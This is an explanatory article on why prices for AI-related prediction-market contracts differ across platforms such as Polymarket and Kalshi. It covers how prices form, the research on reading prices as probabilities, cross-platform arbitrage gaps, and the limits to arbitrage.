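# How to read AI prediction-market prices that differ between platforms

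## AI prediction markets and what their prices mean

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. Each contract names an event and a deadline, for example that OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system as capable as a person), and its shares pay a fixed sum if the event happens by then. The University of Iowa has run a small prediction market on American elections since 1988. Later commercial sites are much larger. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) cites a count by the investment firm a16z crypto, which found that traders bought and sold contracts with a face value of $123.6 billion in October 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

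Most of that money is bet on sports. A small part is bet on AI, and journalists and analysts quote the resulting prices as odds. Several platforms often list what looks like the same AI event, often at different odds. Understanding the difference requires knowing how prices form.

### Shares, orders and the number on the screen

A YES share pays $1 if the stated event happens, a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't, and the losing share pays nothing. Someone who holds one of each collects $1 either way, so the two prices should add up to about $1.

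Polymarket, one of the two largest platforms, explains in its documentation how shares are created. When one person offers 60 cents for a YES share and another offers 40 cents for a NO share, the platform uses their combined dollar to create one share of each. The winner's profit is therefore the loser's stake. Either person can sell their share before the event is decided if there is a buyer.

The order book lists all open offers to buy and sell. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price any seller accepts. In Polymarket's example, the bid for YES is 34 cents and the ask is 40. The spread is the difference between them, 6 cents, and the midpoint is the price halfway between them, 37 cents. Polymarket displays the midpoint as "37%", although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would receive 34. When the spread exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket instead displays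 the price of the last trade, which may be old.

Depth is the amount of money that people can trade at or near the quoted price. If sellers offer 200 shares at 40 cents and the next offer is at 45, a buyer who wants 1,000 shares pays 45 cents or more for the other 800. Some platforms have no order book and instead use a fixed formula that moves the price with every purchase. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, point out that such differences in trading mechanisms can by themselves keep two platforms' prices apart, even when traders on both believe the same thing.

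A single market page can show several prices for the same outcome. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is a contract on the stock-market debut of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In early November 2026 the leading outcome, a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion, cost 68.3 cents for YES and 37.3 cents for NO. Buying NO at 37.3 amounts to selling YES at 62.7, so the bid was 62.7, the ask 68.3 and the midpoint 65.5. The midpoint appeared as a percentage at the top of the page, but the chance was listed as 68 percent in the FAQ and 62.8 percent in a paragraph of commentary. Comparing the 68 with another platform's midpoint could make the platforms appear to differ by a few points when their midpoints were the same.

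The same page lists eight outcomes, exactly one of which will pay. Buying one YES share in each would have cost $1.14, for a certain return of $1. The eight midpoints add up to about $1.01, so they behave much as probabilities should, but nobody could have traded at them.

### Why people read a price as a probability

A trader who thinks an event has a 50 percent chance values a YES share at 50 cents, so buying one at 40 cents brings an expected profit of 10 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 30 percent would rather buy NO. Purchases on each side move the price until they balance, and one might expect the balance to be at the traders' average opinion.

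The economist Charles Manski showed that it need not. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about expected profit, whose budgets have nothing to do with their beliefs, and who therefore stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. Each pair of shares takes the YES price from one side and the NO price from the other. If YES costs 75 cents, then three quarters of all the money staked must be on YES. Since everybody stakes a full budget, three quarters of the traders must believe that the chance exceeds 75 percent. In general the price π solves

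π = the fraction of traders whose belief is above π,

and that fixes the average belief only within the interval from π² to 2π − π². Manski's example was a contract in 2002 on the removal of Saddam Hussein by June 2003, which traded at 75 cents. The average belief behind that price could have been anything from about 56 to about 94 percent. At 15 cents, roughly where some AGI contracts trade, the interval runs from about 2 to 28 percent.

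Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that hardly anybody bets like that. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, gave their traders logarithmic utility, a standard way of describing people for whom each further dollar matters less. Such a trader, with wealth y and belief q, buys

y × (q − π) / (π × (1 − π))

shares, a negative number meaning NO shares. The stake grows in proportion to the disagreement with the price, and when purchases of YES and NO balance, the price equals the average belief exactly.

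For example, three traders might each have $100 and put the chance of an event at 30, 40 and 80 percent, an average of 50. Under Wolfers and Zitzewitz's rule, the price settles at 50 cents. The 80 percent trader buys 120 YES shares, while the 30 and 40 percent traders buy 80 and 40 NO shares. Under Manski's rule, the price settles at 40 cents. The 80 percent trader puts $100 on YES, the 30 percent trader puts $100 on NO, and the 40 percent trader, who is indifferent at that price, puts $20 on YES and $80 on NO. The traders' beliefs are the same in both cases, so the 10-cent difference comes only from how much they bet.

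Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared market prices with average beliefs under a range of attitudes to risk. When beliefs varied over a band of ten percentage points, the two usually differed by no more than one point. The difference grew as beliefs spread out, and it was largest for prices near zero or $1. On the eve of the 2004 American election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while polls found that about 62 percent of the public expected him to win. Under every set of assumptions they tried, the average belief that fitted both facts was close to 55 percent. This is reassuring for an election, where everyone has seen the same polls. It is less reassuring for AGI, where informed people disagree enormously and prices are low, because those are the conditions under which price and average belief differ most in their model.

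In their model, if richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is an average of traders' beliefs weighted by wealth. Two platforms with different customers can therefore show different prices without either price being wrong.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, conceded that price and average belief may differ, but argued that nobody had claimed otherwise. The claim was that prices predict events well, and Manski had not refuted it. This seems right for someone who wants to know about the event rather than the traders, but whether prices predict well has to be checked against contracts that have already paid out. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of contracts on economic statistics, lists payment for risk, trading fees, spreads, thin depth and stale quotes as things other than belief that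 affect prices.

Forecasters judge a track record with two measures, calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If fifty contracts all traded at 20 cents and ten of the events happened, the prices were perfectly calibrated. If only five happened, the frequency was 10 percent and the prices were too high. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. A lower score is better. For the fifty contracts with ten successes, each success contributes (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and each failure 0.2² = 0.04, so the score is (10 × 0.64 + 40 × 0.04) / 50 = 0.16.

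Calibration and the Brier score can rank forecasts differently. Suppose a rival forecaster gave 60 percent to the ten events that happened and 10 percent to the forty that did not. Those forecasts are badly calibrated, since all of the 60 percent events happened. But their Brier score is 0.04, a quarter of the prices' score (lower is better), because they separated the two groups and the prices did not.

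### Money, play money and no trading at all

People trade with real money on Polymarket, Kalshi and PredictIt. Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and settles them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single firm maintains. It directs US customers to a separate American site. Kalshi is an American platform that also handles orders from outside brokers such as Robinhood. PredictIt is an older and much smaller American site for political contracts. It operated under a letter in which the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, agreed not to act against it. The regulator withdrew that letter in August 2022.

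Manifold is a market where users trade play money and can open a contract on any subject. Metaculus has no shares. Its users submit probabilities, which the site combines into one forecast. Neither site pays users real money for spotting a mistake, though reputation provides some incentive, and Metaculus has a good reputation for accuracy. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, credits the site with ten years of well-calibrated forecasts but adds that institutions almost entirely ignored them.

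### The AI contracts on offer

Leaderboard contracts draw the most trading. They usually pay out on the company whose model ranks first on a stated day on Arena, a site that ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare their answers. In mid-October 2026, Polymarket's contract for that month priced Google at 70 percent, Anthropic at 23 and OpenAI at less than 1, as 吳 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news service in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. The name "best AI model" is loose. DeFi Rate, a guide for traders, explains that the December contracts use Arena's text ranking with one setting switched off, so a model can lead the coding ranking and still lose. Kalshi lists individual models, while Polymarket lists companies. The rules of the January 2026 contract, as reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January*, break ties alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI.

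Kalshi also has a market on which company will lead the coding ranking of LiveBench, a set of tests that its makers rewrite regularly so that models cannot memorise the answers. The market pays out on the company in first place at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. In late August buyers were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight assessors gave Anthropic a median chance of 35 percent and OpenAI 36.7 percent, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The panel gave a 9.5 percent chance that a company Kalshi does not list would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing.

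Release contracts are bets on whether a model will be released by a certain date. In March 2026, PredictMarketCap, which collects prices from several platforms, showed Polymarket contracts that put the chance of Claude 5 being released at 4 percent by the end of that month and 22 percent by the end of April. Betting on such contracts can grow quickly when a launch is near. The Information reported that bets on a single new OpenAI model came to nearly $10 million in late 2025. The same article put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2026 at 11 to 15 percent on Kalshi and Polymarket. By late April 2026, one such contract stood at 16 percent on Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. These contracts depend on an announcement, which a company controls, rather than on the arrival of the technology. Traders on Manifold were betting on the arrival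 of AGI itself, and thought it about equally likely to come before or after 2036.

Another group of contracts covers company events, such as a stock-market debut by Anthropic or a takeover of the search company Perplexity before 2027. Contracts on laws are fewer and smaller. Struct listed one on whether a moratorium on AI data centres would pass before 2027, at 96.9 percent. That may not be the chance of a national moratorium, because it depends on which legislature's vote counts under the contract.

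Polymarket reports that the Anthropic contract drew $319,365 between 19 August and early November 2026, an average of about $40,000 for each of its eight outcomes. That is close to the median of $42,000 that Asterisk found in early 2026 among contracts it judged potentially useful to people other than gamblers.

Trading volume on leaderboard markets is harder to pin down. Asterisk counted $25 million on all questions about which laboratory would have the top model, but Accrue's copy of Polymarket's data has $29 million on the January 2026 contract alone. About a quarter of that was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that finished far from the top. The two counts most likely measure different things. "Notional" volume values each share at its $1 face value, so a Meituan share sold for a tenth of a cent adds $1 to notional volume but only a tenth of a cent to a count of money paid. Large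 volumes on very unlikely outcomes are therefore weak evidence that anybody has thought hard about the price.

Traders put far more money into sport than into AI. On one day in April 2026, a single basketball game between Detroit and Orlando drew $4.8 million on Polymarket, against about $307,000 for the busiest AI contract, according to Orrery's *AI prediction markets*. Asterisk put sport at roughly 90 percent of Kalshi's volume, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together at over 80 percent of Polymarket's. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) put Kalshi's volume in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion, of which some $68 billion involved parlays, bets that pay only if several results all come true. Elections bring in large sums in bursts. During a spike in November 2024, traders staked $400 million on a contract about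 Donald Trump's inauguration and $327 million on one about Romania's annulled presidential election. An AI contract with a million dollars behind it is large for its kind but a tiny share of its platform's trading.

### One event, two prices

The law of one price in economics says that two things that pay the same should cost the same. Suppose a YES share on some AI event costs 40 cents on platform A, and a NO share on the same event costs 52 cents on platform B. A trader buys one of each for 92 cents. The YES share pays $1 if the event happens and the NO share pays $1 if it doesn't, so the trader collects $1 either way. This trade, called arbitrage, makes 8 cents, a return of nearly 9 percent, and requires no opinion about AI.

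Arbitrage should also close the price gap that makes it profitable. A NO price of 52 cents corresponds to a YES price of about 48, so the two platforms in effect quote 40 and 48 percent. Every purchase of YES on A pushes the lower figure up, and every purchase of NO on B pushes the higher one down, until the pair costs $1. Gebele and Matthes include an allowance in this condition for fees, spreads and similar costs on both sides. If those come to 3 cents for the pair, traders have a reason to keep buying only until it costs 97 cents, so a remaining gap of 3 cents would be normal.

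Arbitrage should close a price gap only if people can trade with real money on both platforms and the contracts pay on exactly the same event. It can't close a gap between Polymarket and Metaculus, because Metaculus doesn't sell contracts. A trader who trusts Metaculus can bet on Polymarket accordingly, but that is an ordinary bet and can lose. If two contracts have different rules, a trader who buys opposite sides may lose both bets. Even when both conditions hold, prices can differ, and Gebele and Matthes found average gaps of 2 to 4 percent between equivalent contracts on different platforms.

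An official drafting a rule, or a company planning around a competitor's release, has to decide whether 40 or 48 is nearer the truth, or at least how far to trust either price, while the trader with one share on each side does not. The outcome will be little help in judging which price was better, because the event happens once or not at all and both prices are consistent with either result.

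## How large the gaps are and how long they last

A gap of 8 points, such as the one between 40 and 48 percent, is wider than usual but not rare. The best evidence comes from Gebele and Matthes, who collected contracts from ten platforms from 2018 to August 2025, identified those that paid on the same event, and compared their prices. They found an average gap of 2 to 4 percent, and in many pairs one platform's price stayed higher than the other's for most of the time that both contracts were open.

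### Matching contracts across platforms

Events have no standard code like the ones that identify a company's shares on every stock exchange, so somebody has to read the descriptions to find out whether two platforms are offering contracts on the same event. Gebele and Matthes had to sort 102,275 events, each consisting of a question and all its possible outcomes, from Kalshi, Polymarket, PredictIt, Futuur and six smaller blockchain-based platforms. To qualify, a platform needed at least fifty contracts with more than $500 traded on each. They excluded sports contracts, sites that copy bookmakers' odds, and Metaculus and Manifold, which don't use real money.

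Checking every event against every other would take about ten billion comparisons, so the search narrowed the candidates in stages. A language model first put each event into one of twenty categories. Two contracts remained a possible match only if they were on different platforms, in the same category and open during overlapping periods. That left about 10,000 candidates for each contract. An embedding model then turned each contract's text into a list of 3,072 numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the twenty nearest candidates went on to the last stage. In that stage, a language model compared the conditions under which each contract in a pair would pay, and classified the pair as equivalent, subset or unrelated.

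One person then labelled two samples of 1,000 pairs by hand. The first sample consisted mostly of unrelated pairs, so the near-perfect agreement on it is not very informative. The second came from the last stage, where the decisions are hard, and agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By that person's count, the language model's check reduced the rate of false matches to below 2 percent.

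Under a "benefit of the doubt" rule, the language model was to treat two contracts as equivalent if one named a widely accepted data source and the other named none, unless the source would realistically change the result. This is sensible for sorting 100,000 events, but small differences in contract terms can make similar contracts resolve differently. The person and the model both misjudged one such case, in which Kalshi's contract on the day's highest temperature in New York used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket's used one at LaGuardia Airport. The matched data probably contain a few more pairs that only look identical, which would tend to have large, lasting price differences. A few such pairs would hardly change a typical figure, but they could explain some of the extreme ones.

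About 6 percent of the events had a match on another platform. The median contract lasts just over a day, but the matched ones typically stayed open for several weeks. Until late 2022 there were rarely more than 100 matched pairs open in any six-week period, and almost all concerned politics. By 2025 there were regularly more than 1,200. About 8 percent of Polymarket's contracts had an equivalent elsewhere, compared with 2 percent of Kalshi's, because Kalshi lists many more events. An AI event that appears on two platforms is therefore unusual and, like other matched events, probably prominent and slow to resolve.

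### The typical gap

Price and fee data were good enough for comparison on seven of the ten platforms. For these, Gebele and Matthes took the 1,000 most heavily traded matches and measured how far the total cost of a guaranteed $1 payout fell below $1. They assumed a 1.5 percent fee and a one-cent spread on Kalshi, no fee and a one-cent spread on Polymarket's order book, and a 6 percent fee on Futuur. Even in the most heavily traded contracts, the remaining gap was typically 2 to 4 percent.

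The remaining gaps of 2 to 4 cents are measured after trading costs, so the displayed prices differ by more. Trading a Kalshi–Polymarket pair is assumed to cost roughly 2 or 3 cents, which puts the displayed prices some 4 to 7 points apart. A difference between 45 percent on one platform and 50 on the other is therefore ordinary.

A gap of the same size in cents matters more when the price is low. A 3-cent gap between 50 and 53 percent would change few decisions. Between 12 and 15 percent, about where contracts on an AGI announcement trade, the same gap makes the higher estimate a quarter larger than the lower.

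Heavier trading made the gaps smaller but did not remove them. Gebele and Matthes recorded the largest gap that each matched pair sustained for at least an hour, and these maximum gaps fell only slowly as volume rose. They measured volume as the geometric mean of daily trading on the two platforms, so a pair could not count as busy because of heavy trading on one platform alone. With $100,000 a day on one platform and $100 on the other, the geometric mean is about $3,200, while the ordinary average is about $50,000.

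How long the gaps lasted depended on the pair. For many pairs of equivalent contracts, a trader could have locked in a profit after costs for nearly 100 percent of the time both contracts were trading, while for many others the share was near zero. The pairs near zero often involved a platform with high fees, such as Futuur, where the fee used up the difference in displayed prices. In most of the pairs near 100 percent, one platform priced the event higher throughout. In a smaller number, the platform with the higher price changed, but prices swung so widely that a profit was available almost all the time.

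A gap seen today will probably still be there next week, with the same platform on the high side. Averaging each platform's price over a month removes daily noise but not this kind of gap. The two prices may not agree until the contracts pay out.

### How far to trust the figure

The 2 to 4 percent figure is a good estimate for busy contracts on politics, finance and cryptocurrency, but there are several reasons to be careful about applying it to other contracts.

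For platforms with an order book, Gebele and Matthes use midpoint prices and assume a one-cent spread. That spread is about right for a contract with millions of dollars in it but much too small for many AI contracts. The leading outcome of the Anthropic valuation contract, for example, had a spread of 5.6 cents. If the matching contract on another platform had an equally wide spread, paying the ask on both would cost a trader 5.6 cents more than the midpoints suggest, and a gap that looked like 3 cents of profit under the study's assumptions would be a loss. Gebele and Matthes argue that their approximations, if anything, understate how far prices diverge, but for thinly traded contracts the assumed spread overstates the gaps a trader could profit from.

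The 1,000 matches also mix equivalent contracts with subset contracts and sets of outcomes that the researchers assembled from several platforms, so the typical figure does not describe equivalent pairs alone. The matches do not include Manifold or Metaculus, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how far a play-money price or a community forecast usually lies from a Kalshi price.

The study's most striking number, a 1,219 percent return, deserves the least weight because it comes from a simulated trader who always chose the highest yield on offer. In Gebele and Matthes's simulation, the trader started in 2022, entered the equivalent pair with the highest yield, held it until it paid, and then chose the next one, making 15 trades in 800 days. The return works out to about 19 percent per trade, several times the typical gap. Earning a typical 3 percent on each of 15 trades would have returned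 less than 60 percent in total.

The simulation therefore covers only the 15 best opportunities among thousands of pairs, and matching errors are concentrated there. If two contracts differ in a detail that the matching missed, their prices can be far apart for good reason, and a rule that always picks the highest yield will pick them. The result also doesn't include a trade size, which matters because $100 could grow to $1,319 in a market where nobody could have invested $100,000.

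Many pairs in the study offered annualised returns above 200 percent at their best moment, and some above 1,000 percent. A gain of 3 percent on a contract that pays in five days comes to about 220 percent a year, so an ordinary gap can produce such a return if the deadline is close. Gebele and Matthes report that the highest returns came mainly from short waiting times and much less from large mispricing.

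### The 2024 presidential election

Gebele and Matthes found that, before the result of the 2024 American presidential election, Polymarket and Kalshi prices for a Trump victory were about 3 cents apart on average after costs, and up to 7 cents apart for sustained periods. One would expect traders to remove a gap in this market if they did so anywhere. The election was the busiest event that prediction markets had ever had, with $3.3 billion traded on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi. Everyone could see the same polls, and neither platform charged a trading fee on the contract.

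The comparison used rolling three-hour windows and kept only price differences that lasted at least half an hour. This rules out momentary glitches, though it may also put the average somewhat above the gap a trader would have found at a random moment. The contracts also differed slightly. Polymarket paid when the main news networks called the race, and Kalshi paid on the inauguration. Kalshi's was in effect a subset contract, which should never cost more than Polymarket's, so a higher price on Kalshi offered a certain profit. A higher price on Polymarket could partly reflect the chance that the networks' winner would not take office, although 3 to 7 points would be a large premium for that risk.

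Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, also found lasting gaps in the same election, using different data. They collected prices every five minutes from Polymarket, Kalshi, the British betting exchange Betfair and six bookmakers, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest probability at each moment. The gap averaged 7.2 percentage points before Kalshi opened its election contract on 4 October 2024 and 4.2 points between then and the vote.

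These numbers are larger than tradable gaps for two reasons. With up to nine platforms, the distance from highest to lowest is at least as large as the gap between any two of them. Aktuğ and Torul also left the bookmakers' profit margins in. A bookmaker who thinks a race is even might pay back $1.91 for each dollar bet on either side, which converts to a 52.4 percent chance for each, so 2.4 points of apparent disagreement come from the bookmaker's margin. The bookmakers also changed their odds in fewer than 1 in 200 of the five-minute intervals, so old prices remained after news.

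The older platforms' prices must still have moved closer together in October, because adding a platform can't reduce the distance between the highest and lowest price at any given moment. Aktuğ and Torul estimated that the gap fell by 3.2 points even after allowing for volatility and how close the race was. They warn that they can't separate the effect of Kalshi's arrival from that of the approaching vote.

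Prices do not necessarily agree as the deadline nears. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political contracts on Kalshi, Polymarket, PredictIt and the Iowa market over the last five weeks of the campaign. Prices for identical contracts diverged, and arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks. Gaps can still be smaller in October than in the summer, even if they widen towards the end of the month.

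Another comparison, by Ng and colleagues, covered Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and the broker Robinhood. According to the summary in Nechepurenko's *Price as Focal Point* (2026), the platforms' probabilities for the same event differed over long periods. Polymarket's price tended to move first and Kalshi's to follow, but the gap between them remained. So traders on one platform can react to another platform's price without closing the gap. *Price as Focal Point* also includes a chart in which the Polymarket–Kalshi gap exceeds 2 points in every week of the campaign's last stretch, but the chart is schematic and should not count as a separate measurement.

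### Intrade and Betfair in 2012

Lasting price gaps existed before today's platforms. *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) tracked prices for the 2012 presidential election on Betfair and on Intrade, a Dublin prediction market that has since closed. At 4 p.m. Eastern time on 3 October 2012, a seller on Betfair was asking 19.6 cents for a share that would pay $1 if Mitt Romney won, while a buyer on Intrade was bidding 29.8 cents for the same share. Anyone with accounts on both could have made 10.2 cents per share before fees.

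This evidence is better than the later kind in one respect, because Rothschild and Pennock compared the bid on one platform with the ask on the other and so did not have to guess the spread. They put a small investor's remaining costs at about 3 percent in a typical case and 6 percent at most. They looked at ten busy contracts on the party primaries and the general election and found misaligned prices in all of them.

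The gap on Barack Obama's victory was the most persistent. Betfair's price was higher than Intrade's on all but two days of 2012 before the vote, both at the start of the year, and the difference went back to March 2011. The two prices were more than 5 points apart on 64 of the last 85 days of the campaign. The gap grew as the election approached, although money invested at that stage would have been tied up only briefly. It peaked at more than 23 points at 8:05 p.m. on election night, hours before the contracts were due to pay. A gap of similar size in the same direction in 2008 had collapsed by the middle of October.

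Quoted prices can be out of date, so Rothschild and Pennock tested the gaps with their own money. Over eight days they randomly chose which contract to trade and bought matching positions on both platforms for $3,686 in total. They earned 6.38 percent in three months after transaction costs, so the gaps were real, at least for someone investing a few thousand dollars. The trades had no measurable effect on prices, and the widest gap up to that point appeared at midnight after the last trade.

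The 2012 study covers two platforms and one election. Its difference of 5 points or more was larger than the 3 cents that Gebele and Matthes found for 2024, but the two results can't show that gaps have shrunk over the years, because the platforms, costs and methods differ. The pattern is similar, though. Prices can stay higher on one platform for months, even in a contract that thousands of people are watching, and the gap may widen as the deadline approaches.

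### After August 2025, and AI contracts

No published study appears to have matched contracts across platforms and compared their prices using data from after August 2025. Trading has grown enormously since then, which might have narrowed the gaps, though the earlier data suggest it would have done so only partly.

Two newer papers come close to this question without answering it. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) used complete order books from sampled hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026 to calculate what a trader would have paid at each moment for a given number of shares, which the study of ten platforms could not do. But it covered only Polymarket, and tested whether prices were consistent with each other across the outcomes of questions where exactly one of several outcomes pays. It found inconsistencies that would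 have been profitable after fees. From older transaction records, running to the end of 2025, it estimated that traders had made $1.12 million in total by exploiting such inconsistencies, a small sum for a platform of that size. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) compares how Polymarket and Kalshi settle their contracts, but its matching of contracts between the two platforms is still unfinished.

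There also seems to be no separate measurement for AI contracts. Gebele and Matthes used a language model to sort events into twenty categories, including "AI & Computing", but they don't report a price gap for that category. They have promised to release the dataset, so somebody could calculate one.

For now, any figure for AI is an extrapolation from elections and other heavily traded subjects. AI contracts have much less money in them than the 2024 election had, and in the data on ten platforms, thinner trading went with wider gaps. Their real spreads are also wider, which enlarges the displayed gap and means that more of it consists of trading costs. A gap of 4 to 7 points between Kalshi and Polymarket is ordinary even for heavily traded contracts, and a somewhat larger one would not be surprising on a thin AI contract. By itself, such a gap is weak evidence that traders on one platform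 know something that traders on the other don't. A gap of 15 or 20 points is outside the typical range, and the most likely explanations are that the contracts have different rules or that hardly anybody could trade at one of the quoted prices.

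## Why traders do not close the gaps

Traders can leave a gap open even when it lets them buy a guaranteed dollar for 96 cents. The costs, risks and shortages of capital that stop them from closing it are called limits to arbitrage. Finance textbooks define arbitrage as a trade that needs no capital and carries no risk, but Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that real arbitrage almost always needs capital and is usually risky, and that a few specialists do most of it with other people's money.

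### When a gap widens before it closes

Shleifer and Vishny begin with two futures contracts, which are agreements to trade German government bonds at a set price on a later date. One trades in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. If the contracts are identical, an arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will make DM5,000 by the delivery date. The two exchanges require deposits totaling DM6,500.

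Suppose the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same. The trade has become twice as attractive to a newcomer, but the arbitrageur who already holds it must immediately pay the Frankfurt exchange another DM5,000. An arbitrageur who can't raise the money has to close the position at a loss.

When a gap widens and the trade loses money, an arbitrageur with plenty of personal wealth would cover the loss and might well add to the position. A fund manager may not be able to. The clients see the loss but don't know the details of the trade, so they can't tell whether the cause was bad luck or a bad manager, and it is reasonable for them to take some money out. The money available for the trade therefore shrinks after a loss, when the gap is widest and the trade is most profitable.

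Shleifer and Vishny's model has three dates and one share that will certainly be worth $1 at date 3. The arbitrageurs know this, but their clients don't. Other traders are too pessimistic and will spend only 70 cents on the share at date 1. The arbitrageurs have 20 cents and spend all of it. The price is the total spent, 90 cents, so holding the share until date 3 would earn 11 percent.

At date 2 the pessimism deepens, and the pessimists will spend only 60 cents. If the arbitrageurs still had 20 cents, the price would be 80. But their holding has lost value, and for every dollar of loss their clients withdraw a further 20 cents. The withdrawals leave less money to support the price, so it falls further and the loss grows. The price settles at 76.4 cents, and the arbitrageurs have 16.4 cents left. Buying at this price and holding until date 3 would earn 31 percent, almost three times as much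 as at date 1, but the arbitrageurs have just sold about 4 percent of their holding to repay clients.

In this example the withdrawals affect the price less than the loss itself does. If the clients had withdrawn nothing, the price would have been 77.1 cents, a difference of less than a cent. The difference would be larger if clients were quicker to withdraw.

If the arbitrageurs think the pessimism is more than 35 percent likely to deepen, they keep some cash for date 2 in case the gap widens. At 50 percent, they invest only 17.4 cents, and the price at date 1 is 87.4 cents instead of 90.

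Shleifer and Vishny think something similar happened to commercial bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Funds that specialised in cheap shares bought heavily as prices fell, lost most of the money they managed when prices kept falling, and had to sell. The shares later did very well, but many of those funds no longer existed.

They also consider why the effect might be small. Clients may be slow to withdraw their money, a manager with varied investments may be able to wait, and new investors could step in. They answer that lenders usually demand repayment as soon as the collateral loses value, and that outsiders rarely have the knowledge or reputation to take over a specialised trade. A later paper, *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, describes investors with little capital who got round the limits by finding overvalued companies and credibly revealing what they knew, which brought the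 prices down. This method is of little use between prediction markets, because everyone can already see both prices.

Buyers of event contracts pay in full at the start, so nobody can demand more money from them later. Someone who buys a pair of opposite shares for 92 cents and holds it to the end collects $1, provided that the contracts pay on the same event. But if the gap widens from 8 cents to 15 before then, the pair is worth only 85 cents, a paper loss of nearly 8 percent. A fund whose clients want their money back at that point has to sell at 85 cents.

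An individual trading with personal savings can ignore the paper loss. There is little evidence on how much prediction-market arbitrage uses clients' money, and most of the known profits are small, so client withdrawals probably matter less here than in the bond market. The need for capital matters more. Shleifer and Vishny observed that professional arbitrage concentrates in bonds and currencies, where traders can work out what something is worth and collect their profit quickly. Traders may be able to work out what a contract on an AI event is worth, but they can't collect their profit quickly if it pays out in a year.

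### Twin shares and bitcoin

In 1907, Royal Dutch and the British company Shell agreed to run their businesses as one and divide the cash between their two sets of shareholders in a fixed ratio, so their share prices should have kept to a fixed ratio too. De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, followed this pair and eleven others between 1980 and 2002. The prices of Royal Dutch and Shell differed from the correct ratio by 10 percent on average, and at the extremes Royal Dutch was 36 percent too cheap or 20 percent too expensive relative to Shell. Across the twelve pairs, the average difference ranged from 4 to 12 percent.

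These were large companies with heavily traded shares. Buying the cheaper twin and betting against the more expensive one earned up to almost 10 percent a year after costs and an adjustment for market risk. But the prices had no set date by which they had to meet, and in some cases an arbitrageur would have waited almost nine years. Meanwhile the gap could widen, and brokers would then demand more money. De Jong and colleagues think such volatile returns deterred arbitrageurs with limited capital or patience.

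Two comparisons support that explanation. Some companies list the same share in two countries, and a trader can convert one listing into the other almost at once. Those prices typically stay within 1 percent of each other. And when the companies behind six of the twelve pairs announced that they would merge each pair into a single share, the prices converged sharply around the announcement, because an end date was enough to bring in arbitrageurs even though the merger was still months away.

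Event contracts have an end date, so they resemble the twins after a merger announcement more than before it. If the lack of an end date were the only obstacle, gaps between prediction markets should be small.

Bitcoin prices suggest that national borders are another obstacle. In *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets*, Makarov and Schoar (2019) compared trades on 34 exchanges in 19 countries. From December 2017 to early February 2018, bitcoin cost on average over 15 percent more in South Korea than in the United States, and 40 percent more for several days. The difference from the United States was about 10 percent for Japan and 3 percent for Europe, while prices on exchanges within one country usually differed by less than 1 percent. Over those months, traders could have made at least $2 billion by buying bitcoin where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive.

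Unlike a Royal Dutch share, a bitcoin is the same everywhere, and its owner can send it to any exchange. The difficulty was getting ordinary money out of Korea. A trader who bought bitcoin in America and sold it in Korea ended up with Korean won, and Korean residents and companies moving more than $50,000 a year out of the country had to explain the transfer to the authorities, who might refuse it. Makarov and Schoar tested this explanation by looking at trades between cryptocurrencies, which involve no ordinary money. While the dollar price of bitcoin differed by more than 20 percent between Korea and America, the price of ether, another cryptocurrency, measured in bitcoin differed by only about 3 percent. Both comparisons used the same exchanges, so a general distrust of Korean exchanges would not explain why the first gap was so much larger.

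The gaps are still not fully explained. Large institutions can probably get round the rules on moving money, and Makarov and Schoar were surprised by how large the gaps were.

### Separate positions on separate platforms

A YES share on Polymarket and a NO share on Kalshi may together be certain to pay $1, but nobody will exchange the pair for a dollar today. Gebele and Matthes say the gaps persist mainly because traders can't offset a position on one platform against a position on the other and must hold both until the contracts pay. Strictly speaking, a trader can sell both shares earlier, but that brings a profit only if the gap has narrowed, and it may not narrow unless other traders commit money to the same trade.

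The pair also takes far more capital than the bond futures did. The futures deposits of DM6,500 were less than 3 percent of the bonds' value, so a 2 percent price gap brought a 77 percent profit on the money put in. With a gap of the same size between two platforms, a trader pays 98 cents to earn 2. Paying in full protects the trader from demands for more money, but the return is so low that few people with large sums would bother.

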